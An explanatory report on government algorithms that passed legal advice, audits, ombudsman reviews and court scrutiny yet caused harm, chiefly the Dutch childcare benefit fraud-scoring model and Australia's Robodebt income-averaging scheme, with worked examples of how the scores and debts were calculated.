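# Public sector algorithms that passed official checks and still caused scandal

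## What it means for an algorithm to pass official checks

Governments use algorithms to calculate benefits, choose whom to investigate for fraud and apply penalties. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) defines an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition covers both a division sum and a machine-learning model. An official check is any formal examination meant to establish that such a system is lawful or sound. Lawyers, ministers, auditors, regulators and judges may carry out these checks before or after the system goes into use.

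Some public sector algorithms have passed official checks and still done serious harm. In Australia, a Cabinet committee approved the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt and the Ombudsman later cleared it, but the scheme used an illegal method to collect more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, as SBS reported. In the Netherlands, the tax administration scored childcare benefit claims for fraud risk and demanded large repayments from thousands of families. The highest administrative court upheld its strict approach until 2019. In England, after the government cancelled the 2020 exams, the exam regulator Ofqual consulted the public and tested several models before calculating students' grades. The government abandoned those grades four days after A-level results day.

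### Three meanings of "lawful"

It is tempting to call all of these systems lawfully deployed, but the phrase runs together three quite different situations.

In Robodebt, the Dutch childcare case and the Dutch checks on student grants, officials treated the system as lawful while it ran, but a court or regulator later found that it had been unlawful. Earlier checks had either missed this or failed to stop it. The Australian Government, in its response to the Royal Commission (a public inquiry), said Robodebt ended in 2020 because the Federal Court found it unlawful. The Dutch data protection authority called the tax administration's handling of childcare applicants' dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The same authority found the scoring of students discriminatory and therefore unlawful, the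 Dutch technology site Computable reported.

Australia's automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments was lawful at launch. From 2018 the law said that an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person who persistently missed obligations, such as appointments, without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", so that somebody had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concluded that these later cancellations were contrary to law. Other parts of the system may not have been lawful even before the change. In 2020 the department's IT staff found an error that kept an estimated 1,165 people in the penalty stage for too long.

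No authority with the power to rule on their legality has found the remaining three systems unlawful. The English government withdrew the calculated grades before a court could decide on them, and Amsterdam dropped its welfare fraud model, Smart Check, after a pilot. In Sweden, the data protection authority, IMY, opened a case in June 2025 on the social insurance agency's fraud scoring. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case that November without settling the question of legality, because the agency had since stopped using its machine-learning risk profile. According to Computer Weekly, a Swedish inspectorate had found in 2018 that the algorithm's design did not meet the standard of equal treatment, but the agency rejected that finding.

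The cases give only limited support to the idea that a system can satisfy the law and still cause a scandal. Four of the seven systems were unlawful for at least part of the time they were in use, and the legality of the other three is undecided. Most of the cases do support the narrower claim that someone whose job was to examine the system examined at least part of it, and the system kept running.

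### The checks, in the order a system meets them

A government system can meet seven main kinds of check, roughly in the order below. Many systems skip one or more of them.

| Check | Question it answers | Who sets its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Does the law allow the plan, as the client describes it? | The department that asks |
| Cabinet or parliamentary approval | Should the government adopt, fund or legislate for the plan? | The ministers and officials who draft the proposal |
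| Privacy or equality impact assessment | What could the system do to people's privacy or to protected groups, and what would reduce the risk? | The agency that plans the system, above a legal minimum |
| Testing | Does the software follow its specification, and does a model reproduce known results? | The team that builds or owns the system |
| Internal or contracted audit | Does the system meet stated criteria? | The client, often the agency itself |
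| Ombudsman or regulator inquiry | Did the agency act properly, or comply with a particular law? | The inquiring body, within its statute |
| Tribunal or court | Was this decision lawful? | The parties, through the case they bring |

**Legal advice** depends on the question asked and the facts supplied. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) recounts that one department's legal team sought advice in September 2017 to justify Robodebt's central method, income averaging (dividing a person's yearly income equally over 26 fortnights), while others were questioning whether it was lawful. Legal advice can also fail without such pressure. When the Australian employment department drafted the 2022 change to jobseeker penalties, its policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what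 the new wording implied. The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had given no legal consideration to the change's effect on automated cancellations.

**Ministers and legislators** work from a summary. The package that contained Robodebt was one of 51 social services proposals for the 2015–16 budget. The Royal Commission found that the paper before the Cabinet committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacles to it, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme. The approval shows that ministers wanted the proposed savings and compliance activity, but it is very little evidence about a method that the paper left out.

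**Impact assessments** deal more directly with the system, but the agency usually writes its own, and sometimes it doesn't write one. The Dutch government's internal audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, examined how the student finance agency, DUO, chose students for home visits to check whether they lived away from their parents. Its *Onderzoeksrapport DUO Beheersing privacyaspecten proces uitwonendencontrole* (2023) found no data protection impact assessment for this work, although DUO had a procedure for producing one, fraud investigations required one, and DUO's own compliance advisers had recommended one in late 2022.

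An equality assessment can also miss a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature that tracks a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. DUO scored students on their age, their type of education and the distance between their address and their parents'. A student's background was not a criterion, but students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, as NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) explains. The algorithm was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background high risk as students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The inputs alone do not reveal this disparity. Auditdienst Rijk looked at them and concluded from the documents that DUO had used no special categories of personal data (the legal class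 that includes ethnic origin) to build its list. Finding a proxy requires comparing the scores of different groups, which takes information about ethnic origin or migration background that the scoring file may not contain.

**Testing** checks whether software does what its owner specified. The Australian employment department ran functional tests before each release to confirm that code and workflows matched the "business rules", the department's own translation of law and policy into instructions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not be assured that these tests compared the system with the legislation. Software that follows the business rules will pass even if the rules are out of date. Developers of predictive models can also run a back-test, where they run the model on past data and count how often it reproduces the known results. A back-test treats those results as correct, so it carries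 over any error or prejudice in them.

An **audit** can be the most searching of these checks. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards. The paper distinguishes internal audits, by an organisation's own team, from external audits, by independent parties. A contracted audit falls somewhere between the two, since an outside firm does the work but the client pays and chooses the question. The result of any audit depends on its scope, meaning the questions the auditor is commissioned or empowered to answer. For example, DUO commissioned the 2023 audit of its home visits to answer a question about the protection of personal data.

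Even an auditor that sets its own questions may depend on others to identify the algorithms. For its 2021 report, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the government, asked ministries to report their most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms. Almost all the ministries said they had no complete list. The Court concluded that the government's algorithms had a limited effect on private citizens, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the ministries' selection. The Court called its overview adequate but not comprehensive.

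**Ombudsmen and regulators** can usually open an inquiry on their own initiative and ask for documents. An ombudsman typically makes recommendations, while a data protection authority can impose fines. Both rely heavily on what the agency gives them. For example, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 inquiry that cleared Robodebt.

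**Tribunals and courts** decide individual cases. Terry Carney, a member of the Australian appeals tribunal, ruled repeatedly that Robodebt was unlawful. But he sat in the tribunal's first tier, where hearings are private and decisions are unpublished, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Other people with the same kind of debt therefore could not read his rulings. A published judgment from a higher court can affect many more people, but somebody has to bring the case and the agency has to let it reach judgment.

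The European Union's AI Act adds conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a system meets legal requirements before it goes on the market or into use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. Depending on the type of system, either the provider or an outside organisation carries out the assessment.

### Procedure, model and outcome

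Two auditors of the same system can report very different things without either making a mistake, because they may be examining different aspects of it.

A check on *procedure* tests whether the right arrangements exist, such as a legal basis, a division of responsibilities, an impact assessment and a person who takes the final decision. DUO passed such a check in 2023, when it obtained an ISO 9001 certificate for its organisation-wide quality management. Auditdienst Rijk also mostly examined procedure. It found, for instance, that a member of staff selected the students for home visits, so no student faced a wholly automated decision. That matters in data protection law, but it matters less to a student near the top of a list that the computer had sorted by risk score.

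A check on the *model*, which may be simple arithmetic, tests whether the calculation is right and how well its results match the facts. In 2017 the Ombudsman's office was satisfied that Robodebt calculated debts accurately as long as the agency had all the right information, according to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*. That condition is crucial because the scheme used averaging when it did not have a person's earnings for each fortnight.

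A check on *outcomes* counts who received a letter, a visit or a demand for money, how many of them had done nothing wrong, which groups they came from and how it harmed them. Auditdienst Rijk stated that it had not examined whether DUO's process might have unintended and undesirable outcomes in relation to data protection law, and that its report gave no assurance. About six months later the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, after the consultancy PwC had investigated who received the checks. DUO's students could have been counted in 2023 too, but Auditdienst Rijk had been commissioned to answer a different question.

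### Why a good accuracy figure can hide heavy losses

A hypothetical agency illustrates the gap between model and outcome. It pays 100,000 claims, of which 1,200 contain an overpayment. Its model flags 1,000 claims for fraud. Investigators eventually find that 800 of those contain an overpayment and 200 do not. The 200 are false positives, claims that the model flags although nothing is wrong with them.

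The model does well on paper. It is wrong about 600 claims (200 false positives and 400 missed overpayments), so its accuracy is 99.4 per cent. Four out of five flags are right. It flags about 0.2 per cent of the 98,800 claims with no overpayment.

Suppose the agency stops payment as soon as the model flags a claim, and demands €10,000 back. Two hundred households that owe nothing then face demands totalling €2 million, and have no benefit to live on while they dispute them. If an official instead reads each flagged file and clears the 200 before any letters go out, those households lose nothing. The model and all its percentages are the same in both cases. Only the agency's response to a flag differs, and a test of the model doesn't cover that.

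The averages can also hide who the 200 wrongly flagged claimants are. If half of them belong to a group that makes up a tenth of all claimants, members of that group are wrongly flagged at nine times the rate of everyone else, while overall accuracy is still 99.4 per cent. A model input that acts as a proxy for group membership could produce this pattern.

The Mandarin reported that about 20 per cent of the people who received a first Robodebt letter owed nothing once they had supplied more information, and that the Ombudsman's 2017 report described this as consistent with the earlier manual process. That may be a fair comparison of rates, but it leaves out the number of people affected. The 2015 proposal projected 866,857 interventions, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, and a fifth of that is about 173,000. The 20 per cent figure also includes only people who managed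 to show they owed nothing. Somebody who owed nothing but never saw the letter, or could not find payslips from five years earlier, would have been counted as a correct flag.

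## Fraud scoring of Dutch childcare benefit claims, 2013–2019

Dutch parents who work or study can claim childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of a nursery, after-school club or childminder. The benefits service, Toeslagen, which was part of the tax administration at the time, pays the benefit monthly in advance, based on the parent's expected income and hours of care. After the year ends, the service sets the final amount, and the parent repays any excess. Few people can predict their income exactly, so even careful parents sometimes owe money.

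Between 2013 and 2019, a statistical model ranked claims by risk, which determined whose papers an official would examine. If the official found even a small gap in them, the tax authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. The model did discriminate, as accounts of the scandal often emphasize, but it did not determine how much anyone had to repay.

### How the model scored a claim

The service built its "risk classification model" for childcare benefit and rent benefit in a hurry. In spring 2013 the Dutch media were reporting heavily on the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits. On 25 April the tax administration's managers decided to bring the model forward, and the next day the service signed a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Staff developed and tested the model over a long weekend, from 27 to 30 April, and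 began using it straight afterwards. This timeline comes from Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing at which a Deloitte manager named Koemans testified under oath. He had joined in mid-June 2013 and did not know how the weekend's tests had gone.

Deloitte supplied ten temporary staff in total, mostly before the summer of 2014. They helped make the model "self-learning", which meant re-estimating it every month from new examples, and helped apply it to all claims. The service kept responsibility for everything else, including privacy, and its contract with Deloitte set no data protection requirements. Koemans knew of no functional design, the document that normally sets out what software must do, and never saw written reasons for the choice of indicators. Colleagues had told him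 that Deloitte offered a team with broader expertise but that the service wanted only the technicians.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November, describes how claims were scored each month. Just before payment, the service's main computer system drafted a decision on every claim. The model used these drafts and extra data, such as the number of people registered at the claimant's address, to give each claim a risk score between 0 and 1.

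The method was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique. Each indicator *x* has a weight *w*, and the model adds up the weighted values:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, a claim with z = −3 scores 0.05, which matches the average score the ministry reported. One unfavourable indicator that adds 1.5 to z raises the score to 0.18, and three such indicators raise it to 0.82. More than 90 per cent of real claims scored below 0.2, so a claim normally needed several unfavourable indicators to get near the top of the list. Koemans recalled that people at the top typically had eight to twelve.

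Staff had programmed a few dozen possible indicators, and the model used ten to fifteen of them in a typical month. The indicators for childcare benefit included the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, income, earlier benefit debts, age, the number of children and whether the parent had a partner. The software set the weights and thresholds itself. It might find, for instance, that errors were more common among parents who lived over ten kilometres from the nursery. As far as Koemans remembered, the same distance threshold applied nationwide, so a parent in a thinly populated district was treated like a parent in Rotterdam.

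One indicator recorded whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the risk score. The service had included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because its staff had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality. Claimants with Dutch and another nationality scored the same as those with only Dutch nationality. The data protection authority's objection to how the tax administration handled dual nationality concerned other uses of the data. The service dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

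The team estimated the model's weights from claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. In 2013 these came mostly from earlier manual reviews. Later the team added claims the model had picked, cases from tips and themed checks, and some random samples. Without random samples, a team that trains a model on its own selections gets no information about errors among the people it ranks low. An earlier witness had told the parliamentary committee that there were no random samples. Koemans said his team had drawn them up and got some of the results back, but nobody had written a report on them. When a committee member put it to him that the model kept fishing "in the same corner of the pond", he had no explanation.

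The examples also reflected what officials counted as an error. The ministry noted that a parent's contribution to the childcare bill often weighed heavily in the score, because officials had found more errors among parents who paid a small contribution. Parents on low incomes get the largest subsidy and pay the smallest contribution, so this indicator was probably a proxy for poverty.

After scoring, the service removed claims that had not changed, were for a lower amount, had recently been checked or were already under objection. It sent the rest to manual review from the top of the list down, until that month's staff capacity ran out. Whether a parent came under review therefore depended partly on who else had claimed and how many reviewers were available. Koemans remembered lists of 100 to 150 claims per benefit each month, occasionally 300. Later lists must have been longer, since the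 ministry's totals for 2014 to 2019 average about 370 childcare claims a month.

While a claim awaited review, the service held back the payment or, for parents already receiving benefit, the increase they had asked for. New claimants could wait several months. Reviewers did not know a claim's score or why it had been selected. This may have kept the nationality indicator from influencing their judgement directly, but it also meant they could not go straight to the likely mistake or tell a parent why the service was asking for documents. In a 2021 pilot of a replacement, the service told reviewers why a claim had been selected and had them tell the claimant.

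To measure the model's quality, the service's experts looked at the selected claims on the day of each run and gave the percentage that they also considered high-risk. Koemans put it at 90 to 95 per cent, and managers used it to decide whether to accept that month's model. But the experts judged the claims before anybody had asked a parent for evidence. The percentage therefore showed only that the model and the officials had similar ideas about who was suspicious, and the model had learned from the officials' earlier judgements.

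### Who the model picked

The ministry compared the people under review with all claimants only after parliament asked for it. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which it sent to parliament in April 2022, gives these averages for childcare benefit from 2015 to 2019:

| | Selected for review | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
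| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Age of citizen service number (median) | 2 years | 28 years |

On these figures, parents without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely to be reviewed as parents with it, and single parents were about twenty times as likely as parents with a partner. The pattern was similar for rent benefit, where 31 per cent of the people selected had no Dutch nationality, compared with 7 per cent of all claimants.

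The ratios may overstate the model's effect. The service reviewed only new claims and requests for more money, whereas the comparison group contains everyone receiving the benefit in mid-year. New claimants probably include more recent arrivals in the country. The ministry also pointed out that low-income families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. Neither point seems likely to explain a gap this wide, and the ministry conceded in November 2021 that it could not rule out bias in the model.

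The disparity remained after the service deleted the nationality indicator from the childcare model. In November 2019, at the request of a committee advising on the benefits system, officials profiled the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year. Of these claimants, 21 per cent had no Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 per cent of the rest. One possible reason is that the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, the indicator in the last row of the table. The Dutch government issues this number to each resident, and according to the service's own impact assessment, the indicator was used to work out how long somebody had been in the Netherlands.

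The ministry's main defence of using nationality was that it never led to selection by itself. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) adds that a selected claimant who differed on one characteristic would probably still have been in the highest risk group. The ministry inferred this from group averages, and it may well hold for people at the top of the list. It does not hold for people just above the cutoff set by the reviewers' capacity, because a small addition to their score determined whether they were selected. Nobody can now count these people, since the weights changed every month and the ministry says it cannot isolate the effect of a single indicator.

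### What a review did to a family's benefit

*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2024) covers 26,054 childcare reviews of 20,022 people between 2014 and 2019. Officials stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of these reviews, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. The average award before review was €9,971, and the average change was a cut of €4,488. In roughly 4,700 reviews the cut was larger than €10,000. Not all of this became debt, because a mid-year cut could also lower the payments for the remaining months.

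Many of the parents counted in the 63 per cent had not answered a letter, so the figure does not show how many claims contained an error. The service sent 18,306 requests for documents about childcare benefit and received no documents in response to 7,946 of them. By law it had to send a reminder before it stopped a benefit. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, a study from late 2024 for which the service's staff went through 2,400 old files, shows that it rarely did. The sample included 100 childcare benefits that officials had stopped after the model selected them. The service had asked for documents in 92 of those cases and had received no reply or an incomplete one in 88. It had sent a reminder in six of the 88.

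A parent's reply might be missing because the claim was false, or because she had moved, had not understood the letter, or had sent papers that the service then lost. The ministry acknowledged in its November 2021 letter that the service wrongly corrected benefits when it failed to record documents properly. In the childcare part of the sample, 67 of 600 claimants selected by the model objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded at least in part. Reviewers' final verdicts were also used to train the model, so a lost document could contribute to similar parents being rated high-risk.

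### The all-or-nothing rule

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. According to a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 8 December, until October 2019 the service could treat an entire claim as unjustified if an official found that a small part of this contribution was unpaid or that some information was missing. It could then stop the benefit and recover what it had already paid.

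A parent whose childcare cost €10,500 in a year might have received €10,000 in benefit and had to pay the other €500 herself. If she could not prove that she had paid it, under the strict rule she had no right to any benefit for that year and had to repay all €10,000. Under a proportional rule, she would have kept 95.2 per cent of the benefit, because she could prove €10,000 of the €10,500 in costs. She would have kept €9,524 and repaid €476, so the strict rule made her debt 21 times as large. Repaying the €10,000 over two years would have taken €417 a month, about a third of the average monthly income of the applicants whom the model selected.

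A second decision, whether to grant a personal payment plan, could make such a debt unmanageable. The service offered parents who could not repay at once a standard plan, and they could ask for a personal one based on what they could afford. Before agreeing, the service considered whether the debt was due to "intent or gross negligence". The ministry admitted that officials often applied this label with too little evidence, or too quickly once a debt exceeded a certain amount. Because the all-or-nothing rule produced large debts from small mistakes, the size of a debt was very weak evidence of the parent's intentions.

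The tax administration refused parents with the label a personal payment plan. It could force collection that pushed them below the subsistence minimum, and in some cases it would not cooperate with a voluntary settlement of their debts. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare benefit came under review through the model, 2,023, or about one in ten, later received the label. For rent benefit, where the sums were much smaller, the share was less than one in a hundred. The ministry does not know how many of these labels resulted from the review.

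The model was only one of several ways that parents came under review. Some were identified through group fraud investigations known as CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators), which looked for "facilitators", such as childcare agencies that might be helping clients make false claims. Investigators searched the files for people connected with a suspect, usually all the parents who used the same childcare organisation. The service could then review every one of them, so all of a business's customers could lose their benefit because of a suspicion about that business.

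The service also kept a watchlist. An official could add somebody to it after a fraud signal. Every new claim or change from that person then went to manual review, often for years. The conclusions of those reviews also went into the model's training data.

### What the checks examined

In 2013, the model's first year, the deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator, among other things, and the service explained its approach. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, he then concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. That conclusion was right, and the service needed to count who was being selected. It evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money the model brought in, but by the ministry's account it did not properly examine the results as a whole until the end of 2019.

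Koemans testified that an outside party had carried out a privacy impact assessment early on. Its author interviewed him in spring 2014, but he never saw the result. When the committee asked whether Deloitte had made sure the model complied with privacy law, he pointed to this assessment, to consultations with the privacy regulator and to the agreed division of tasks. But the service's management abandoned the model in July 2020 because nobody had adequately described its privacy risks and the measures against them. Management did not adopt an impact assessment until March 2021, sixteen months after the model's last run.

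Deloitte gave one warning about how the service was using the scores. In January 2016 it told the responsible team leader that the scores were becoming more important across the organisation, including in ad hoc checks. This growing use required an excellent, fully up-to-date model and a better understanding of what the scores meant, but the service had not retrained the model for several months. Koemans did not know what the service did with the warning.

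In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits service, wrote in a memo that the service had acted wrongly in one CAF group investigation and ought to compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice. The memo dealt with how officials had treated those families and did not cover the monthly scoring.

**The National Ombudsman** investigated the same CAF case. In August 2017, his report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* found that the service had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families, and it recommended compensation. Its main finding was correct, unlike that of the Australian Ombudsman's report on Robodebt the same year. But it covered only the families in one investigation, while the model kept selecting parents every month and officials kept applying the same rule to them.

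Only the administrative courts could have ended the all-or-nothing rule by themselves. The highest of them, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, accepted the strict reading of the law for years, so the service could tell its critics that it had no choice. On 23 October 2019 the court changed course and held that the text of the law did not require the all-or-nothing rule. The service could award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and it had to weigh the consequences of recovery.

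Judges saw very little of the model. Parents appealed decisions about missing documents or unpaid contributions, and even the officials who had made those decisions did not know why the claims had been selected. Of the 20,022 people whose childcare benefit was reviewed after selection by the model, only 200 went to court.

The data protection authority was the first outside body to establish that the model was unlawful. In a July 2020 report on the service's use of claimants' nationality, it found that the nationality indicator was discriminatory, and also unnecessary because less intrusive means were available. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. In April 2022 it fined the tax administration another €3.7 million over FSV, a register of fraud signals that listed many people without good grounds. The authority's remit did not cover whether a parent should lose €10,000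 over a missing €500. It learned of a possible second indicator of foreign origin, the age of the citizen service number, only when the ministry reported it on 20 April 2022, more than two years after the model was last run. The Netherlands Court of Audit's technical review of nine government algorithms also came in 2022.

Parliament investigated twice. In December 2020 a committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which established what had happened to the parents and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax service. The government resigned the following month. The report left open how the injustice could have happened, so parliament set up a full inquiry with powers to question witnesses under oath.

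The Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in 2024, more than four years after the model was last run. This was by far the broadest of the checks, covering the legislation, the courts, the budget cuts and the use of data together. The committee concluded that the government and parliament had failed, that the agencies had acted unlawfully and that the judiciary had not protected people. It also criticised the lack of any statistical correction for bias in the model and the spread of unsubstantiated risk scores within the service.

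Each of the earlier checks covered only part of the process, which made the process easier to defend. The service could truthfully say that the model only chose files and that an official made every decision. Officials could truthfully say that they were applying the law, and until October 2019 the highest court agreed with them.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (October 2021) put the model at the centre of the scandal. It argued that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, and that a self-learning "black box" had reinforced the bias and left officials unable to explain why they were investigating somebody. The later figures on selection largely support the charge of discrimination, but they do not show how many of the ruined families were ruined because of the model.

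In its letter of 8 December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën wrote that the CAF investigations had not used the model. Four months later, after questions from journalists, it corrected this statement. The service's screening team, which helped decide whether to open a CAF case, had been adding risk scores to its assessments. The service had also used scores to pick addresses for joint inspections with other agencies and to follow up cases from a partnership against terrorist financing.

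The ministry then hired PwC to find out how far this had gone. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) reports that risk scores had helped to trigger three CAF cases through the screening team's quick scans. In another case, which cited the scores as a reason for investigating, the service examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. Two further cases, involving 130 people, began with samples selected partly on the scores. The scores also helped to select 107 addresses for the joint inspections, and someone's benefit later changed at 11 of them. The numbers PwC could trace were small, but they are probably too low because the service kept no record of the scores it shared internally in response to one-off requests.

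The 2024 file study examined whether officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them, and found no sign of this. For childcare benefit, the researchers compared the model's selections with claims that the service had reviewed only because the amount was high. The government had recognised 146 of 500 people selected by the model as victims of the scandal, and 145 of 500 people reviewed for high amounts. Officials marked the model's selections for manual review of all future changes more often, in 233 of 600 files compared with 186 of 600, but this rarely led to new requests for documents.

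The finding that the model's checks were no harsher than the other checks is good evidence that the harshness was not peculiar to the model, but weaker evidence that the model did little harm. The researchers drew equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and raised benefits from both groups, so the study could not show whether one group lost its benefit more often. They recorded what officials had done without judging whether it was justified. They also acknowledge that the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. Finally, the other checks followed the same all-or-nothing rule, so the model's checks could be no harsher than those and still be severe.

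The model appears to have largely determined who was exposed to the harm, while the rule and the reviewers determined how bad it was. If the service had kept the rule but picked the same number of claims at random, it would still have demanded repayment of whole years of benefit over small gaps in the paperwork. But the burden would have fallen less heavily on single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality, and more of the affected families would have had savings to fall back on. If the service had kept the model but recovered only the disputed part of the benefit, most of the debts would have been far smaller, but the discrimination, delays and demands for documents would have remained.

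The compensation figures also indicate that most victims came under review by some route other than the model. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The service's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling* of January 2024 counted 4,451 recognised victims among the people whose childcare benefit had come under review through the model between 2014 and 2019. The two counts have different dates, and the second leaves out the model's first year, but the difference between them is large. At the end of 2024 the government had still not decided whether to compensate people for having been selected by the model.

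## Australia's Robodebt scheme, 2015–2019

Robodebt calculated debts by simple division, which anybody could have checked on paper, and this calculation caused most of the harm. It had no model that learned from past cases, unlike the Dutch system, where a statistical model picked the families and a harsh legal rule set the size of their debts.

Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits fortnightly. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and Centrelink, the agency that pays them, reduces the payment as earnings rise. The tax office normally holds only a yearly total from each employer. Robodebt used that total to decide what a recipient must have earned in each fortnight on benefits, sometimes six years earlier.

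Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, designed it, and the Department of Social Services handled social security policy and law.

### From a tax record to a debt

Richard Glenn's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), which he published as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, and the later report of the National Anti-Corruption Commission describe the procedure. It had five steps:

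1. Human Services sent the tax office the names of people who had received benefits, and the tax office returned what employers had reported paying them.
2. The system divided each person's yearly earnings equally over the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with the earnings the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the information within 21 days.
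5. If the person did not reply, or gave figures for only some of the fortnights, the system filled the gaps with the average, recalculated the benefit and demanded the difference. It often added a ten per cent recovery fee.

Human Services had matched tax data for years and had used averaging since the early 1980s, but under much stricter conditions. The match produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 that looked riskiest. If the claimant had no payslips, the officer wrote to the employer for payroll records. The department's manual allowed averaging only after the officer had tried "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

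Under Robodebt, Human Services stopped writing to employers and left claimants to find the records themselves. This made each review so cheap that the department planned about 783,000 of them for 2016–17. Fixed rules ranked the files by the size of the discrepancy and the time the person had spent on benefit. Officers had previously reached only the top-ranked files, but from July 2016 the department released all the remaining ones into the automated system.

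### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and then her job ends. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. But her employer tells the tax office that she worked there all year.

Averaging assigns her an income of $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. We can calculate the resulting debt using a simplified benefit rule, under which the full payment is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

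| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none | $550 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | none | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $450 |

The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450 = $5,850, and the ten per cent fee raises the demand to $6,435. The woman was entitled to all of the $7,150 in benefit she received.

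The yearly total and the division in this example are correct, but it is wrong to assume that she earned the money evenly. That assumption is safe for somebody with a steady wage, but people who claim benefits for part of a year have usually just lost or found a job, or have been working irregular shifts.

Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Under the same simplified rule, a man who is on benefit all year and alternates between earning nothing one fortnight and $200 the next should lose $50 in each of 13 fortnights, or $650 in total. His average is $100, so the calculation shows no reduction. Glenn found errors in both directions in real cases.

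The employer's dates mattered because in practice the system spread the money over the period of employment the employer had reported. With the right dates, the woman in the example would have had no debt. But Glenn pointed out that an employer might report a student's two-week jobs in several holidays as one continuous job. Ms H, who complained to his office, had left a business in November 2010 and then claimed benefit, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year. Centrelink demanded $5,874.53. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times. The debt was eventually reduced to zero.

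### The legal advice of 2014 and the cabinet proposal

Lawyers identified the scheme's central fault in the first official check, before the scheme began. In late 2014 they advised Social Services that using averaged income to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with social security legislation. The department told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law.

Human Services' compliance staff had long used averaging as a last resort, and they reasoned that they also had no better information when a claimant failed to answer a letter. They overlooked the payroll records, which an officer under the old procedure would have requested before averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, none of the main people behind the proposal properly understood the provisions that required them to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. They relied on the policy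 guide and on what they believed the department had always done.

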